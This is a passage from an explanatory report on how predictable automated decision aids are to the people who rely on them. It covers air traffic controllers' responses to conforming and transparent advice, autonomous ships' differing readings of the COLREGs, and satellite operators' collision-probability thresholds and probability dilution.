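A person may also accept advice simply because it matches what they would have done anyway. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tried to separate this effect, conformance, from the effect of showing reasons. Their experiment, part of the European project MAHALO, involved 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed the results of 32 because the data from the other two contained errors.

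Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to meet) by hand, working through six scenarios six times each so the researchers could see what that person tended to do. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated assistant that detected conflicts and recommended turns. They could accept a recommendation, alter it, or, in the Swedish version, reject it.

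The recommendations came in three degrees of conformance. Personal advice imitated the individual controller, group advice imitated the controllers as a whole, and optimised advice was not based on their preferences. A learning program produced the optimised advice by adjusting a geometric method that treats other aircraft like repelling charges and the destination like an attracting one. It mainly adjusted how far apart the aircraft should pass and how far ahead to look.

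The experiment also varied transparency across three levels. The lowest showed the recommended heading as a line. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest added a written explanation, including the target distance at the closest point of approach. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs.

Transparency had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, workload and response time. Conformance did have effects, but they changed direction:

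| Simulation | Distance the optimised advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Agreement with the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 | No overall difference; depended on the level of detail |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

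The way the personal advice was made may explain much of this. Westin and colleagues had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, but six examples of a scenario were too few, so they built the personal models by hand from whatever patterns they could find in a controller's repeated solutions. A few controllers were very consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, and how much distance they left between aircraft. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice designed to imitate them, so for them the experiment wasn't really comparing personal advice with impersonal advice.

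The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the scenario and recommended a small turn. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for a much larger gap than most controllers wanted. These differences may help explain why controllers liked the Italian advice better.

An earlier experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, in the MUFASA project, avoided the problem of imitation. The researchers recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts, then presented each controller's own solutions as machine advice, disguised so that the controller wouldn't recognise them. According to Westin and colleagues, the controllers accepted these solutions more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded faster. This is better evidence that conformance matters, because the match was exact. But a replay matches only what a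 controller did on one occasion, and someone who turns the left-hand aircraft one day and the right-hand aircraft the next may reasonably disagree with their own earlier solution.

This variation also limits how predictable conformance can make a system. Controllers can predict a system that conforms to them from their own habits only if they give the same answer each time, and most of these controllers didn't.

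### When an explanation should make people disagree

The distance at the closest point of approach mattered more than the labels "personal" and "optimised". Westin and colleagues divided the controllers into two groups by how close their usual distance was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. As the display became more detailed, responses stayed the same or became more favourable in the closer group, but generally became less favourable in the other.

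In the second Italian scenario, for example, controllers who saw the full explanation typically left the recommended distance unchanged if they were in the first group and changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles if they were in the second. In the first Italian scenario, the second group agreed more with the advice when controllers saw only a line for the heading. With the full explanation, the first group agreed more, though that difference wasn't significant.

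The groups had only seven or nine members each, and the researchers made many comparisons. If they compared the groups on all seven measures in every scenario and at every level of detail, they ran 84 tests, and we would expect about four to be significant by chance. Eleven were, and ten of those favoured the controllers whose preferences were closer to the advice. The measures overlap, so this excess isn't conclusive.

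A useful explanation can lower acceptance, probably because it shows controllers when a recommendation goes further than it needs to. Suppose a controller normally leaves 7 miles between aircraft, and the assistant recommends a turn that would leave 10.7. If the display shows only the new heading, the turn looks reasonable. If it also shows the 10.7 miles, the controller sees that the turn would take the aircraft further off its route than necessary, and reduces it.

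Westin and colleagues expected more transparency to produce more favourable reactions, but the data leaned slightly the other way. They conclude that an explanation should help the operator decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding need not mean more agreement. Since controllers differ in what they consider the best solution, the same explanation can rightly lead one to accept a solution and another to reject it.

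A designer who counts acceptances would therefore misjudge some good explanations as failures. They would also count an explanation that makes people accept everything as a success until the system was wrong, which is probably the more dangerous mistake. To tell whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need to score how people respond to both clearly good and clearly bad advice. The MAHALO experiment couldn't provide this test, since many different turns would have kept the aircraft safely apart. Caskade was meant to provide it, but it is doubtful whether the advice it treated as bad really was.

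The controllers' ratings of their understanding don't settle whether showing the reasoning helps, either. They rated the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" from 1 to 6. In the Swedish simulation, most ratings of the personal advice were already 5 or 6 when the display showed only a line, so a fuller explanation had almost no room to raise them. A controller can also give a 6 after thinking of a plausible reason that wasn't the system's.

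### Did any of these studies test prediction?

Most of these studies tested something other than whether operators could predict the system. Jose and colleagues collected ratings and decisions, Westin and colleagues measured responses to advice already on the screen, and Pharmer and colleagues measured compliance, passing distance and trust. The experiments by van de Merwe's and Madsen's groups came closest, because the third level of situation awareness concerns what will happen next. But if the display draws the planned track, a navigator can answer a question about the ship's next turn by reading it off the screen. A correct answer then shows that the display is legible, but doesn't show that the navigator could have predicted the turn without it.

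While developing their layers, van de Merwe and colleagues had two navigators talk through five traffic situations and asked them how the system would solve each conflict, rather than how they would solve it themselves. This is close to asking whether operators can predict the system, but the purpose was to improve the design, and the system's plan was visible there too.

Researchers could test this properly by hiding the plan. They could show one group of navigators the input and analysis layers, show another group only the ordinary radar picture, and ask both what the ship will do next. If the first group predicted better, they would be learning something from the layers about how the system decides. Researchers could also check whether the advantage lasted after they removed the layers. In the experiment with the diabetes adviser, neither kind of explanation taught people to predict the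 system, which gives some reason for doubt.

In a second test, researchers could leave the plan on the screen and ask the navigator what the ship would do if the traffic changed, for instance if the oncoming vessel sped up by two knots. In the worked example, that could make the ship turn to starboard instead, which the navigator could not tell from the sentence about keeping to the planned course.

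The planner could provide that warning by rerunning its calculation with slightly different speeds for the other vessel, finding where its choice changes, and displaying the result: "Slowing down. Will turn to starboard if the other vessel exceeds 14 knots." The navigator would then have nearly an explicit criterion for this one encounter, even though nobody had written that rule into the planner. The criterion would hold only while everything else stayed roughly the same, and with several ships around there could be too many conditions to list. But the message takes only a few seconds to read, and a researcher could easily test whether it helps navigators predict the turn.

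## Why can ships that follow the same rules act differently?

A display of a ship's planned track helps the people supervising that ship, but navigators on other ships can't see it. They have to predict what the ship will do from the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which are public and bind every ship. The COLREGs contain very few numbers, so programmers who automate ships have to supply the missing ones, and different programmers may choose different values.

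### Three encounters and their missing numbers

The rules that programmers most often encode cover two engine-driven ships in sight of each other. If the ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel. It must keep clear and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead of the other ship. The other ship is the stand-on vessel and must keep its course and speed. A ship overtaking another must give way.

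This tells a navigator who should act and usually in which direction, but the rules are much less specific about when to act and by how much. Rule 8 requires ships to act "in ample time", pass at a "safe distance" and make course changes that are "readily apparent" to the other ship. Rule 16 asks for "early and substantial" action. Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship may act once it becomes apparent that the other isn't responding properly, and must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. Porathe's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* examines several of these phrases from a programmer's point of view and finds that they don't specify miles, minutes or degrees.

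Courts and professional bodies have filled some of the gaps. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) reports that case law treats 35 degrees as the smallest "readily apparent" turn, while common practice often accepts 30. Porathe cites a Nautical Institute guideline of passing 2 nautical miles apart in the open sea and 1 mile apart in restricted waters, but ships often pass closer. Vestre and colleagues found in 13 days of tracking data from Norwegian waters that ships, on average, acted 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point of approach and passed about 0.6 miles apart, with a wide spread. A programmer could defend copying either the guideline or what ships actually do.

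Sometimes the choice of rule depends on a number. Ships are head-on when their courses are "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal", and Woerner and colleagues use a default tolerance of 13 degrees, which an evaluator can change. The COLREGs use a ship's heading, but tracking data also give its direction of travel over the seabed. In a sideways current, the same meeting can be head-on by one measure and a crossing by the other. If two programs use different measures, one ship may treat the meeting as head-on and turn, as both ships should in that case, while the other treats it as a crossing and holds its course as the stand-on vessel.

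Rule 2 is even harder to program. It holds crews responsible for taking any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires, and allows them to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Porathe observes that a navigator who has had an accident has quite possibly broken one of these two parts of the rule.

Ships' duties change when fog or other restricted visibility keeps them from seeing each other. Under Rule 19, neither is then the stand-on vessel, and both must act. Fog often lies in banks, so a ship in clear air may have to apply Rule 19 to another hidden in the fog.

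### One crossing, two settings

Suppose one ship is heading north and another west, both at 10 knots, and they will collide if neither acts. The northbound ship has the other on its starboard side, so it must give way. The range between them closes at about 14 knots.

One programmer interprets "ample time" as a range of 4 miles and another as 2 miles. Both want to pass at least 1 mile from the other ship. For two ships at equal speed on a collision course, a turn of angle θ at range R gives

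passing distance = R × sin(θ/2)

if the other ship holds its course and the turn is instantaneous. Both programmers also require a turn of at least 35 degrees, so that the other crew will notice it.

| | Set to act at 4 miles | Set to act at 2 miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time left before the collision | 17 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Turn needed to pass 1 mile away | 29° | 60° |
| Turn made | 35° | 60° |
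| Passing distance | 1.2 miles | 1.0 mile |

Both ships turn to starboard, pass behind the other vessel and leave it plenty of room. A court might think a turn at 2 miles rather late, but the text of the rules doesn't exclude it. The westbound navigator can predict the direction of the turn from the rules, but not its size, and could be wrong about its timing by eight and a half minutes.

That uncertainty matters because the westbound ship also has to decide when to act. At 3 miles, the northbound ship has not acted. It may be set to act at 2 miles, or it may have failed to detect anything. If the westbound ship is also automated, and its programmer decided that a failure to give way becomes "apparent" at 3 miles, it will turn about four minutes before a northbound ship set to act at 2 miles. The northbound ship's program then has to respond to a stand-on vessel that has changed course. If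 the ships collide, a court may partly blame the westbound ship for acting too soon.

### What the simulations showed

Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) tested such choices in ship simulators in *COLREG 2*, a study for the Swedish research programme Lighthouse. They mostly used AIM, a program that the marine technology company Wärtsilä was developing to suggest manoeuvres to officers. AIM wasn't intended to steer a ship unaided, but the researchers let it carry out its own suggestions. They could change its settings but couldn't read its logic, because Wärtsilä doesn't publish the algorithm.

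Two of those settings start a manoeuvre: the time left before the closest point of approach, and the safety domain, an area around the ship that other vessels should stay out of. AIM's domain is roughly oval and extends further ahead and to starboard than astern and to port. The researchers also looked at how shallow water, buoys and the ship's planned route affected the result.

They first set the time to 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes for a ship that had to give way near the Danish island of Anholt. AIM suggested different kinds of manoeuvre at different times, although one would expect the same manoeuvre, only sharper as time ran short. A nearby buoy that AIM classed as dangerous probably had some influence.

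Next, a 20-knot container ship had to give way to a 14.5-knot tanker in open sea. The time was set to 12 minutes in every run. With the default domains, which reach a little under 0.4 miles ahead, the container ship turned when the two were 4.8 miles apart. When both ships' domains reached 1 mile ahead, it turned at 5.4 miles. When the researchers doubled the tanker's domain, the tanker turned too, although it was the stand-on vessel.

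In a fourth crossing, the container ship was due to pass half a mile ahead of the tanker. The container ship's domain reached only 0.37 miles ahead, so AIM at first found no danger, then switched back and forth, and finally turned the ship to starboard. The new path cut into the tanker's 1-mile domain, so the tanker also turned to starboard. This gave the container ship room to turn back to port, and it then followed the tanker around, keeping the tanker just outside its own smaller domain.

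Overtaking went worse. Rule 17 requires the overtaken ship to keep its course and speed, but it did not do so in any of the runs. Head-on meetings in open water were all safe. Near a shoal, however, AIM turned one ship to port, against the head-on rule. With other settings, AIM obeyed the rule by shrinking the safety domain, and in one run a ship passed 260 metres from the shallows, even though charts can misplace a shoal by more than 500 metres.

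AIM also kept no record of an encounter. After planning a detour, it treated the detour as the ship's route and assessed every later risk against it. As a result, in one run with three ships, one ship's program detected a crossing in which its ship had to give way, while another ship's program detected no conflict because its new route was due to bend away. Both ships then turned at about the same time and had to recalculate. A navigator who knew the COLREGs perfectly could not have foreseen this without knowing the other ship's route.

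The researchers then combined AIM with SHIPMAN, a simulator with a simpler set of rules written by its developer, SEAMADE. In a crossing, SHIPMAN steers for a point behind the other ship. It started this manoeuvre at a range of 30 ship lengths, or about 2.7 miles for a 169-metre ship, so the invented settings of 2 and 4 miles are plausible. The tracks were orderly with some combinations of programs and settings and erratic with others.

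Navigators had handled the same three-ship situations in an earlier Lighthouse project, and their tracks were orderly throughout. Weber and colleagues conclude that the predictability of autonomous ships in traffic "may be poor". They ran the programs in favourable conditions, with calm water, no current and nearly perfect sensor data.

The conclusion is plausible, but nobody in the study tried to predict what a ship would do. The researchers inferred poor predictability from how much the tracks changed with the settings, and they compared the tracks by eye. AIM was also unfinished, and they accept that simple coding errors may explain some of the results. An overtaken ship that never holds its course looks more like a violation of Rule 17 than a different interpretation of it. The crossing results are better evidence that parameters matter, because changing only the settings moved the turn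 and, in one case, made the stand-on ship act.

The human navigators had no common threshold either, yet their tracks were orderly, which suggests that ships can be predictable without published numbers. The navigators may have behaved similarly because they shared training and experience, or because they adjusted as they watched each other. The study can't separate these explanations.

### Scoring compliance

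Woerner and colleagues noticed that researchers often claimed their programs complied with the COLREGs without defining compliance. One program for head-on meetings correctly ruled out turns to port but did not favour turns large enough to be noticed from the other ship. They therefore proposed giving each encounter two scores from 0 to 100%, one for safety and one for compliance with the rules.

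An evaluator picks distances for a preferred passing, the minimum acceptable passing, a near miss and a collision, and gives each a score. The formula fills in the values between them. If the evaluator gives 100% for 1 mile and 60% for a minimum of half a mile, a ship that passes at 0.8 miles scores 84%. A stricter evaluator might prefer 2 miles, give 60% for 1 mile, and count half a mile as a near miss worth 20%. The same passing would then score 44%. The evaluator can also mark down a ship for crossing close ahead of another ship, which is more dangerous than crossing the same distance behind it.

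These scores make the criteria explicit, but the evaluator still has to choose the criteria. Woerner and colleagues deliberately leave that choice open so that a certifying body can set its own pass mark and allow for local custom. The scores' main uses are a "road test" before a ship gets its licence and a reconstruction after an accident.

A bridge team would get less from these scores. The team could calculate the safety score during an encounter, and a falling score might be a sign that a manoeuvre isn't working, but they couldn't use it to predict when the other ship will turn. In the worked example, an evaluator who scored only the passing distance, with 1 mile as the preferred value, would give both ships 100% even though they turned eight and a half minutes apart. Scores could still help indirectly. If one authority published its thresholds, including one for late action, and every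 manufacturer had to meet them, ships would presumably behave more alike.

### Ranking the rules

Sometimes two rules apply and conflict. For example, a deep-draught ship is following a narrow channel when a ferry crosses from its starboard side. The ship must give way under the crossing rule, but the ferry must not get in its way under the rules for narrow channels and for ships constrained by their draught.

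In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues propose a decision tree that ranks the rules for such cases. The program first checks for immediate danger, which overrides everything else. It then checks for vessels with special status (such as those fishing or unable to manoeuvre), poor visibility, and narrow channels or traffic lanes. After these checks, it classifies the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking. It resolves any remaining conflicts using court precedent and the legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one. It then checks that the chosen action is safe, gives the required signals and records its path through the tree.

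In the recorded trace for the ship and the ferry, Rule 18 (special status) outranks Rule 9 (narrow channels), which outranks Rule 15 (crossing), so the ship holds its course and the ferry passes behind it. In another case, the ship must give way to a tanker on its starboard side. A shoal blocks a large turn to starboard and a fishing vessel with higher priority blocks a turn to port, so the program slows the ship down.

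The tree shows clearly which duty comes first, and anyone can check the reasoning. As printed, the line that records the ship's draught has a variable where the ship's name should be. In this notation, that means every vessel is constrained by its draught, including the ferry. This is probably a misprint, but a reader can find it, while an equivalent fault in a neural network would be nearly impossible to find.

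Verma and colleagues want an explanation that would stand up in court, and the trace seems well suited to that. It could also help the ship's own bridge team if the screen showed it before the manoeuvre and they had time to read it. The ferry's crew can't see the trace, so they could predict the result only if they knew the same ranking and knew that the ship was short of navigable water.

The ranking also doesn't supply most of the missing numbers. The program takes "risk of collision" as an input already determined elsewhere, and its answers include phrases such as "reduces speed substantially". Both ships in the worked example could use this tree and record identical traces, yet one could still turn at 4 miles and the other at 2. So far, the evidence for the tree consists of three cases that its designers worked through on paper, assuming perfect sensors and leaving out fog.

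### Common numbers or seamanship?

Weber and colleagues want "clear and universally accepted requirements and standards" for autonomous ships, with a common set of algorithms that reflects how professional mariners behave. In the crossing at 3 miles, for example, if every automated ship had to give way by a published range, a navigator who saw no turn by that range would know something was wrong.

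Porathe opposes writing the numbers into the COLREGs because the text would become very long and still not cover every situation. The right distance depends on traffic, weather and the room available. In a crowded strait, a wide turn away from one ship may create a conflict with another. Local habits vary too. An officer on a ferry that crossed between Sweden and Denmark at more than 30 knots told Porathe that they kept out of the way of everything that moved, whatever the rules required, because the ferry was so fast and manoeuvrable. Porathe would keep the present rules and require automated ships to behave in ways that people on other vessels can understand.

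Weber and colleagues partly agree. They regard the vagueness of the COLREGs as a strength when people apply the rules, and they doubt that any fixed set of values will suit every area and condition. They think the common standard would have to include the adjustments a good officer makes, which would take machine learning and an enormous amount of data. Such a standard would lose much of the simplicity that makes a published number useful.

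Porathe suggests the more modest approach of deriving local values for "early" and "substantial" from one area's tracking data. Weber and colleagues point out that such data omit the weather, radio conversations and boats without transponders, and that what ships normally do in an area may itself be unsafe or break the rules.

The case for flexibility is strongest where people are using it. In the study by Jose and colleagues, the officers who wanted to call the oncoming ships by radio before choosing a manoeuvre were using the kind of judgement Rule 2 allows for. A program with fixed, private settings lacks that flexibility, and it doesn't give other ships the predictability of a published rule either. Publishing the settings of ships run by such programs would reduce their adaptability very little. It would help most if navigators could also tell which ships were automated, and Porathe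 asks whether such ships should carry a special signal.

### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code is voluntary, took effect on 1 July 2026, and covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), a working group is due to resume in December 2026 to plan a phase of gathering experience, and IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

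The code's requirements for supervision are fairly firm. It calls for human oversight and control, and the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on a late draft of the code, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between these requirements and the code's definition of an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under these terms.

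The code addresses predictability less directly. Its objectives include letting all ships "safely coexist without impeding or negatively impacting each other", and it gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. The ordinary collision rules (COLREGs) continue to apply. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* reports that the February draft incorporated them by reference. The code also has sections on transparency, explainability and human override.

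The provisions on failure come closest to an explicit criterion. Each ship needs a defined operational envelope, a description of what it can do and in which conditions. If the ship leaves that envelope, it must enter a fallback state, and the designers must specify the conditions and procedure for this beforehand in a testable form. The ship's own supervisors should therefore know what to expect when something goes wrong, but a passing navigator can't use these provisions to predict when the ship will give way in normal operation.

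The code is goal-based, meaning it states what a ship must achieve but not how. The company seeking approval and the ship's flag state agree on the evaluation criteria, using the safety expected of a conventional ship as the benchmark. Two flag states could therefore approve ships that give way at different distances, one at 4 miles and the other at 2.

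## What does a fixed collision-probability threshold settle for satellite operators?

Most satellite operators move a satellite when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. The collision rules for ships include no comparable number. Anyone can read the satellite criterion, and a computer can apply it. But the probability depends on how precisely the operator knows where the two objects are, and the threshold doesn't determine which of two satellites should move.

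### From a close approach to a decision

Newman and Hejduk, in *Automating Maneuvers*, describe the usual process in the United States. Operators send their satellites' predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres, to a military unit, the 19th Space Defense Squadron. Every eight hours the squadron compares these paths with those of the other objects in its catalogue, typically for the week ahead. If a satellite is predicted to come close to another object, the squadron sends the operator both objects' predicted positions and velocities at closest approach, with the uncertainty in each. The operator calculates the probability of collision and compares it with a threshold. Before moving the satellite, the operator sends the squadron the new path for another check, in case avoiding one object takes the satellite towards another.

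Hejduk and Snow (2024) write in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that the American, European, French and Japanese centres that assess collision risk all work this way, with minor variations.

Where people make the decision, they consider more than the threshold. Newman and Hejduk warn that the probability alone is often not enough, because a manoeuvre based on poor tracking can make the approach more dangerous. NASA's team for uncrewed spacecraft has used two thresholds, 1 in 10 million and 4.4 in 10,000 (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017, *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*). The team ignores encounters below the lower figure, treats those above the higher one as high-risk, and monitors the rest.

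SpaceX's Starlink constellation leaves the decision to software on each satellite. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, some of whom work at SpaceX, describes how the software works. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and projects it 48 hours ahead. If it is going to drift out of its assigned place, it plans a correction. It then checks the resulting path against uploaded data on the objects around it, and keeps changing the path until no encounter exceeds the risk limit. The software normally fixes its plans for the next 12 hours, and only its collision-avoidance part can then change them.

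SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission in July that its satellites now move when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold about 330 times stricter than the common one. The satellites also use criteria based on miss distance, but the filing doesn't give those distances, so outsiders can read only part of the rule.

From December 2025 to May 2026, Starlink's first-generation satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres under these criteria and its second generation made 142,015. That is about 1,100 a day, too many for people to review one by one. One satellite belonging to another operator, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809 of them. The six-month total had already grown from 50,666 in the period to November 2024 to 144,404 in the next (Advanced Television, *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision*, 2025) and 148,696 in the one after that (de Selding,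 *SpaceX*). More satellites, more traffic and a stricter threshold would all increase the total.

### How worse data can lower the probability

Near their closest approach, two orbiting objects follow nearly straight paths relative to each other. Analysts can therefore picture a plane at right angles to this relative motion and estimate where the second object will cross it. The objects collide if the second crosses within a distance R of the first, where R is their combined radius (the sum of their radii).

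The predicted miss distance on this plane is d, and the uncertainty σ is the standard deviation of the error in each direction. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability per square metre at distance d is exp(−d²/(2σ²)) / (2πσ²). The collision circle has an area of πR². When R is much smaller than σ, multiplying the two gives a good approximation:

P = R²/(2σ²) · exp(−d²/(2σ²))

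Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres and the predicted miss distance is 200 metres. Only the quality of the tracking varies:

| Uncertainty σ | Probability of collision | Move at 1 in 10,000? | Move at 3 in 10 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 7 in a million | No | Yes |
| 100 m | 7 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 5 in 100,000 | No | Yes |

If the position uncertainty has a standard deviation of 50 metres, the predicted gap of 200 metres is four standard deviations, so the objects will almost certainly miss. At 100 metres, the gap is only two standard deviations, and the risk of collision is about a hundred times higher. At 1,000 metres, the second object could be almost anywhere within a couple of kilometres, so it is unlikely to pass within the 10-metre radius that counts as a collision.

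The probability peaks at about 9 in 10,000, when σ is 141 metres, and then declines, which analysts call probability dilution. The common threshold triggers a manoeuvre only if σ is between about 65 and 690 metres. If σ is above 707 metres, the threshold can't trigger a manoeuvre even when the best estimate is a direct hit.

The common threshold leads to the same decision, "stay", whether the operator knows the objects will miss or hardly knows where they are. Someone supervising the satellite would need to see the position uncertainty σ as well as the probability to tell these cases apart.

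Poor data sometimes prevent a manoeuvre. SpaceX lists 22 cases in its latest six months in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the predictions for the other object were inadequate, usually because they were inconsistent or came too late. Twelve of the 19 involved inconsistent radar tracking, five involved newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened properly, and two involved satellites whose operators supplied inaccurate predictions or none. An outage of the website that distributes the warnings caused the other three. The 22 cases are few compared with 207,000 manoeuvres, but they include only the failures SpaceX could identify.

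### False confidence and the analysts' reply

Balch and colleagues (2019) argue that dilution is a symptom of a more serious fault, which they call false confidence, in which a method is almost certain to assign high confidence to a false statement. Here the statement is that the satellites will miss. If σ is ten times R, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence in a miss, even for satellites that are about to collide. Tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres and satellites are metres across, so ratios of σ to R above ten are normal.

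Their explanation depends on what is actually random. If two satellites are certain to collide and one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push makes a miss more likely, so a wider spread of possible paths really does mean less danger. Noisy tracking data also widen the calculated spread, but they don't move either satellite. The calculation treats both kinds of spread the same way. Because the probabilities of a collision and a miss must add up to 1, lowering one raises the other, even though an analyst with poor data should be unsure of both.

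Balch and colleagues also prove more generally that a region around the true value of a quantity can always be made so small that nearly all the probability lies outside it. The method will then nearly always give high confidence to the false claim that the true value is outside the region. Such a small region is unimportant in most problems, but it matters to satellite operators because the collision circle is one.

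Even a very low probability threshold can miss collisions. Balch and colleagues calculated how often NASA's threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 would identify two satellites heading for a direct hit. It would do so 91.2% of the time if the uncertainty (σ) is 10 times the satellites' combined radius (R), 64.8% if it is 20 times R, and never if it is more than about 34 times R. For a combined radius of 5 metres, the threshold would miss every collision if the uncertainty were above about 170 metres. The researchers conclude that no single threshold can detect collisions at a consistent rate.

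The approximation above reproduces these figures. For satellites on course for a direct hit,

share missed = threshold × 2σ²/R²

up to a maximum of 100%. With a combined radius of 10 metres, the two thresholds compare as follows:

| Uncertainty σ | Direct hits missed at 1 in 10,000 | Direct hits missed at 3 in 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 2% | 0.006% |
| 300 m | 18% | 0.05% |
| 500 m | 50% | 0.15% |
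| 1,000 m | 100% | 0.6% |

With a threshold as low as Starlink's, the detection rate still varies with the data but stays above 99% over this range, so Balch and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the pursuit of small probabilities unproductive. However, such a low threshold requires a very large number of manoeuvres, and its benefit depends on the stated uncertainty being correct.

NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman concede in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (2019) that the probability can produce a false sense of safety when positions are very uncertain. But they conclude that operators should treat such a diluted probability like any other. They presume that the satellite should stay on its path unless there is evidence for moving it. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder similarly write in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2020) that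 well-informed analysts use a high probability to identify dangerous encounters but don't regard a low one as a guarantee of safety.

The worked example shows why this presumption is reasonable. With an uncertainty of 1,000 metres, the probability is about 1 in 20,000. Taken at face value, this means an operator who always moved would do so about 20,000 times for every collision avoided. Moving would also help less than better tracking. Increasing the predicted gap from 200 metres to 1,000 would lower the probability only from 4.9 to 3.0 in 100,000, because the operator still wouldn't know where the other object was.

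Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Balch and colleagues ask what fraction of impending collisions the threshold would detect, while an analyst deciding whether to move a satellite asks what fraction of similar encounters end in a collision. Because collisions are so rare, a threshold can miss most of them and still classify nearly every encounter correctly.

Risks below the threshold also add up. An operator who took no action in 10,000 encounters, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of collision, would expect an average of 0.5 collisions. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the probability rests on a hidden assumption, so adding it up over many encounters may not give the true long-run frequency of collisions.

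Several alternatives avoid dilution. Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region of uncertainty around each object and moving if the regions overlap, which caps the risk of missing a collision at a level the operator chooses. In a simplified version that catches 95% of direct hits, the satellite moves if the predicted gap is less than 2.45 times the uncertainty (σ). Under this rule, the satellite stays when the uncertainty is 50 metres and moves when it is 100 or 1,000. But with 1,000 metres of uncertainty, it would have to avoid everything predicted to pass within about 2.4 kilometres.

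Cunen and colleagues prefer an established statistical method, the confidence distribution, which by definition has known error rates over repeated use. In their simulation of two satellites that would just touch, the standard calculation gave a higher probability of a miss as the data got noisier. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of runs. For one dataset, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, while the standard calculation gave just under 5%.

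The documentation for Satcat, a software tool for operators, describes a simpler fix for diluted cases, which is to compare the threshold with the highest probability that any level of uncertainty could produce. In the worked example that is 9 in 10,000, so the operator would move the satellite. However, this amounts to moving whenever the predicted gap is under about 600 metres. If the uncertainty is 1,000 metres, the rule would miss about 83% of satellites on course for a direct hit, because they would appear to be further apart than that.

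Hejduk and Snow complain that many proposals for replacements cover the theory but not the practical questions of adoption. One such question is how many extra manoeuvres a replacement would require, since each manoeuvre uses fuel and may interrupt the satellite's work.

### The same threshold on both sides

Suppose two operators publish the same collision-probability threshold of 1 in 10,000, and their satellites are due to pass 200 metres apart. One operator assumes an uncertainty of 50 metres and calculates a probability of 7 in a million, so its satellite stays on course. The other has older tracking data, assumes 100 metres and calculates 7 in 10,000, so its satellite moves. Each operator knows the other's rule but can't predict the other's decision without knowing the other's data.

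Operators often have different data. SpaceX complains that some operators publish no predicted paths, some publish physically impossible ones, and some understate their uncertainty. In 2021, China told the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that its own tracking system had not found a significant probability of collision.

Even when two operators have the same data, they still have to settle which of them will move. Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, recount a 2019 encounter between a Starlink satellite and one belonging to the European Space Agency (ESA). About a week ahead, the collision probability was 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX said it didn't plan to move. The probability later rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA wrote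 to SpaceX again, got no answer because of a fault in SpaceX's email system, and moved its own satellite. ESA could tell from its threshold that somebody should act, but not whether SpaceX was about to. If both satellites had moved, they might have moved into each other's way.

NASA and SpaceX have since settled this by agreement. SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres between their fleets, while NASA announces its own planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to the plan. Starlink's software can therefore predict what NASA's satellites will do, and NASA doesn't have to predict Starlink's manoeuvres. The drawbacks are that SpaceX has to do all the avoiding and NASA can't change its plans at short notice.

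That arrangement doesn't work between two automated constellations, because both may change their plans within hours and the official check runs only every eight hours. NASA and SpaceX faced this problem when a launch placed Starling, four small NASA satellites that also plan their own manoeuvres, close to Starlink's orbits.

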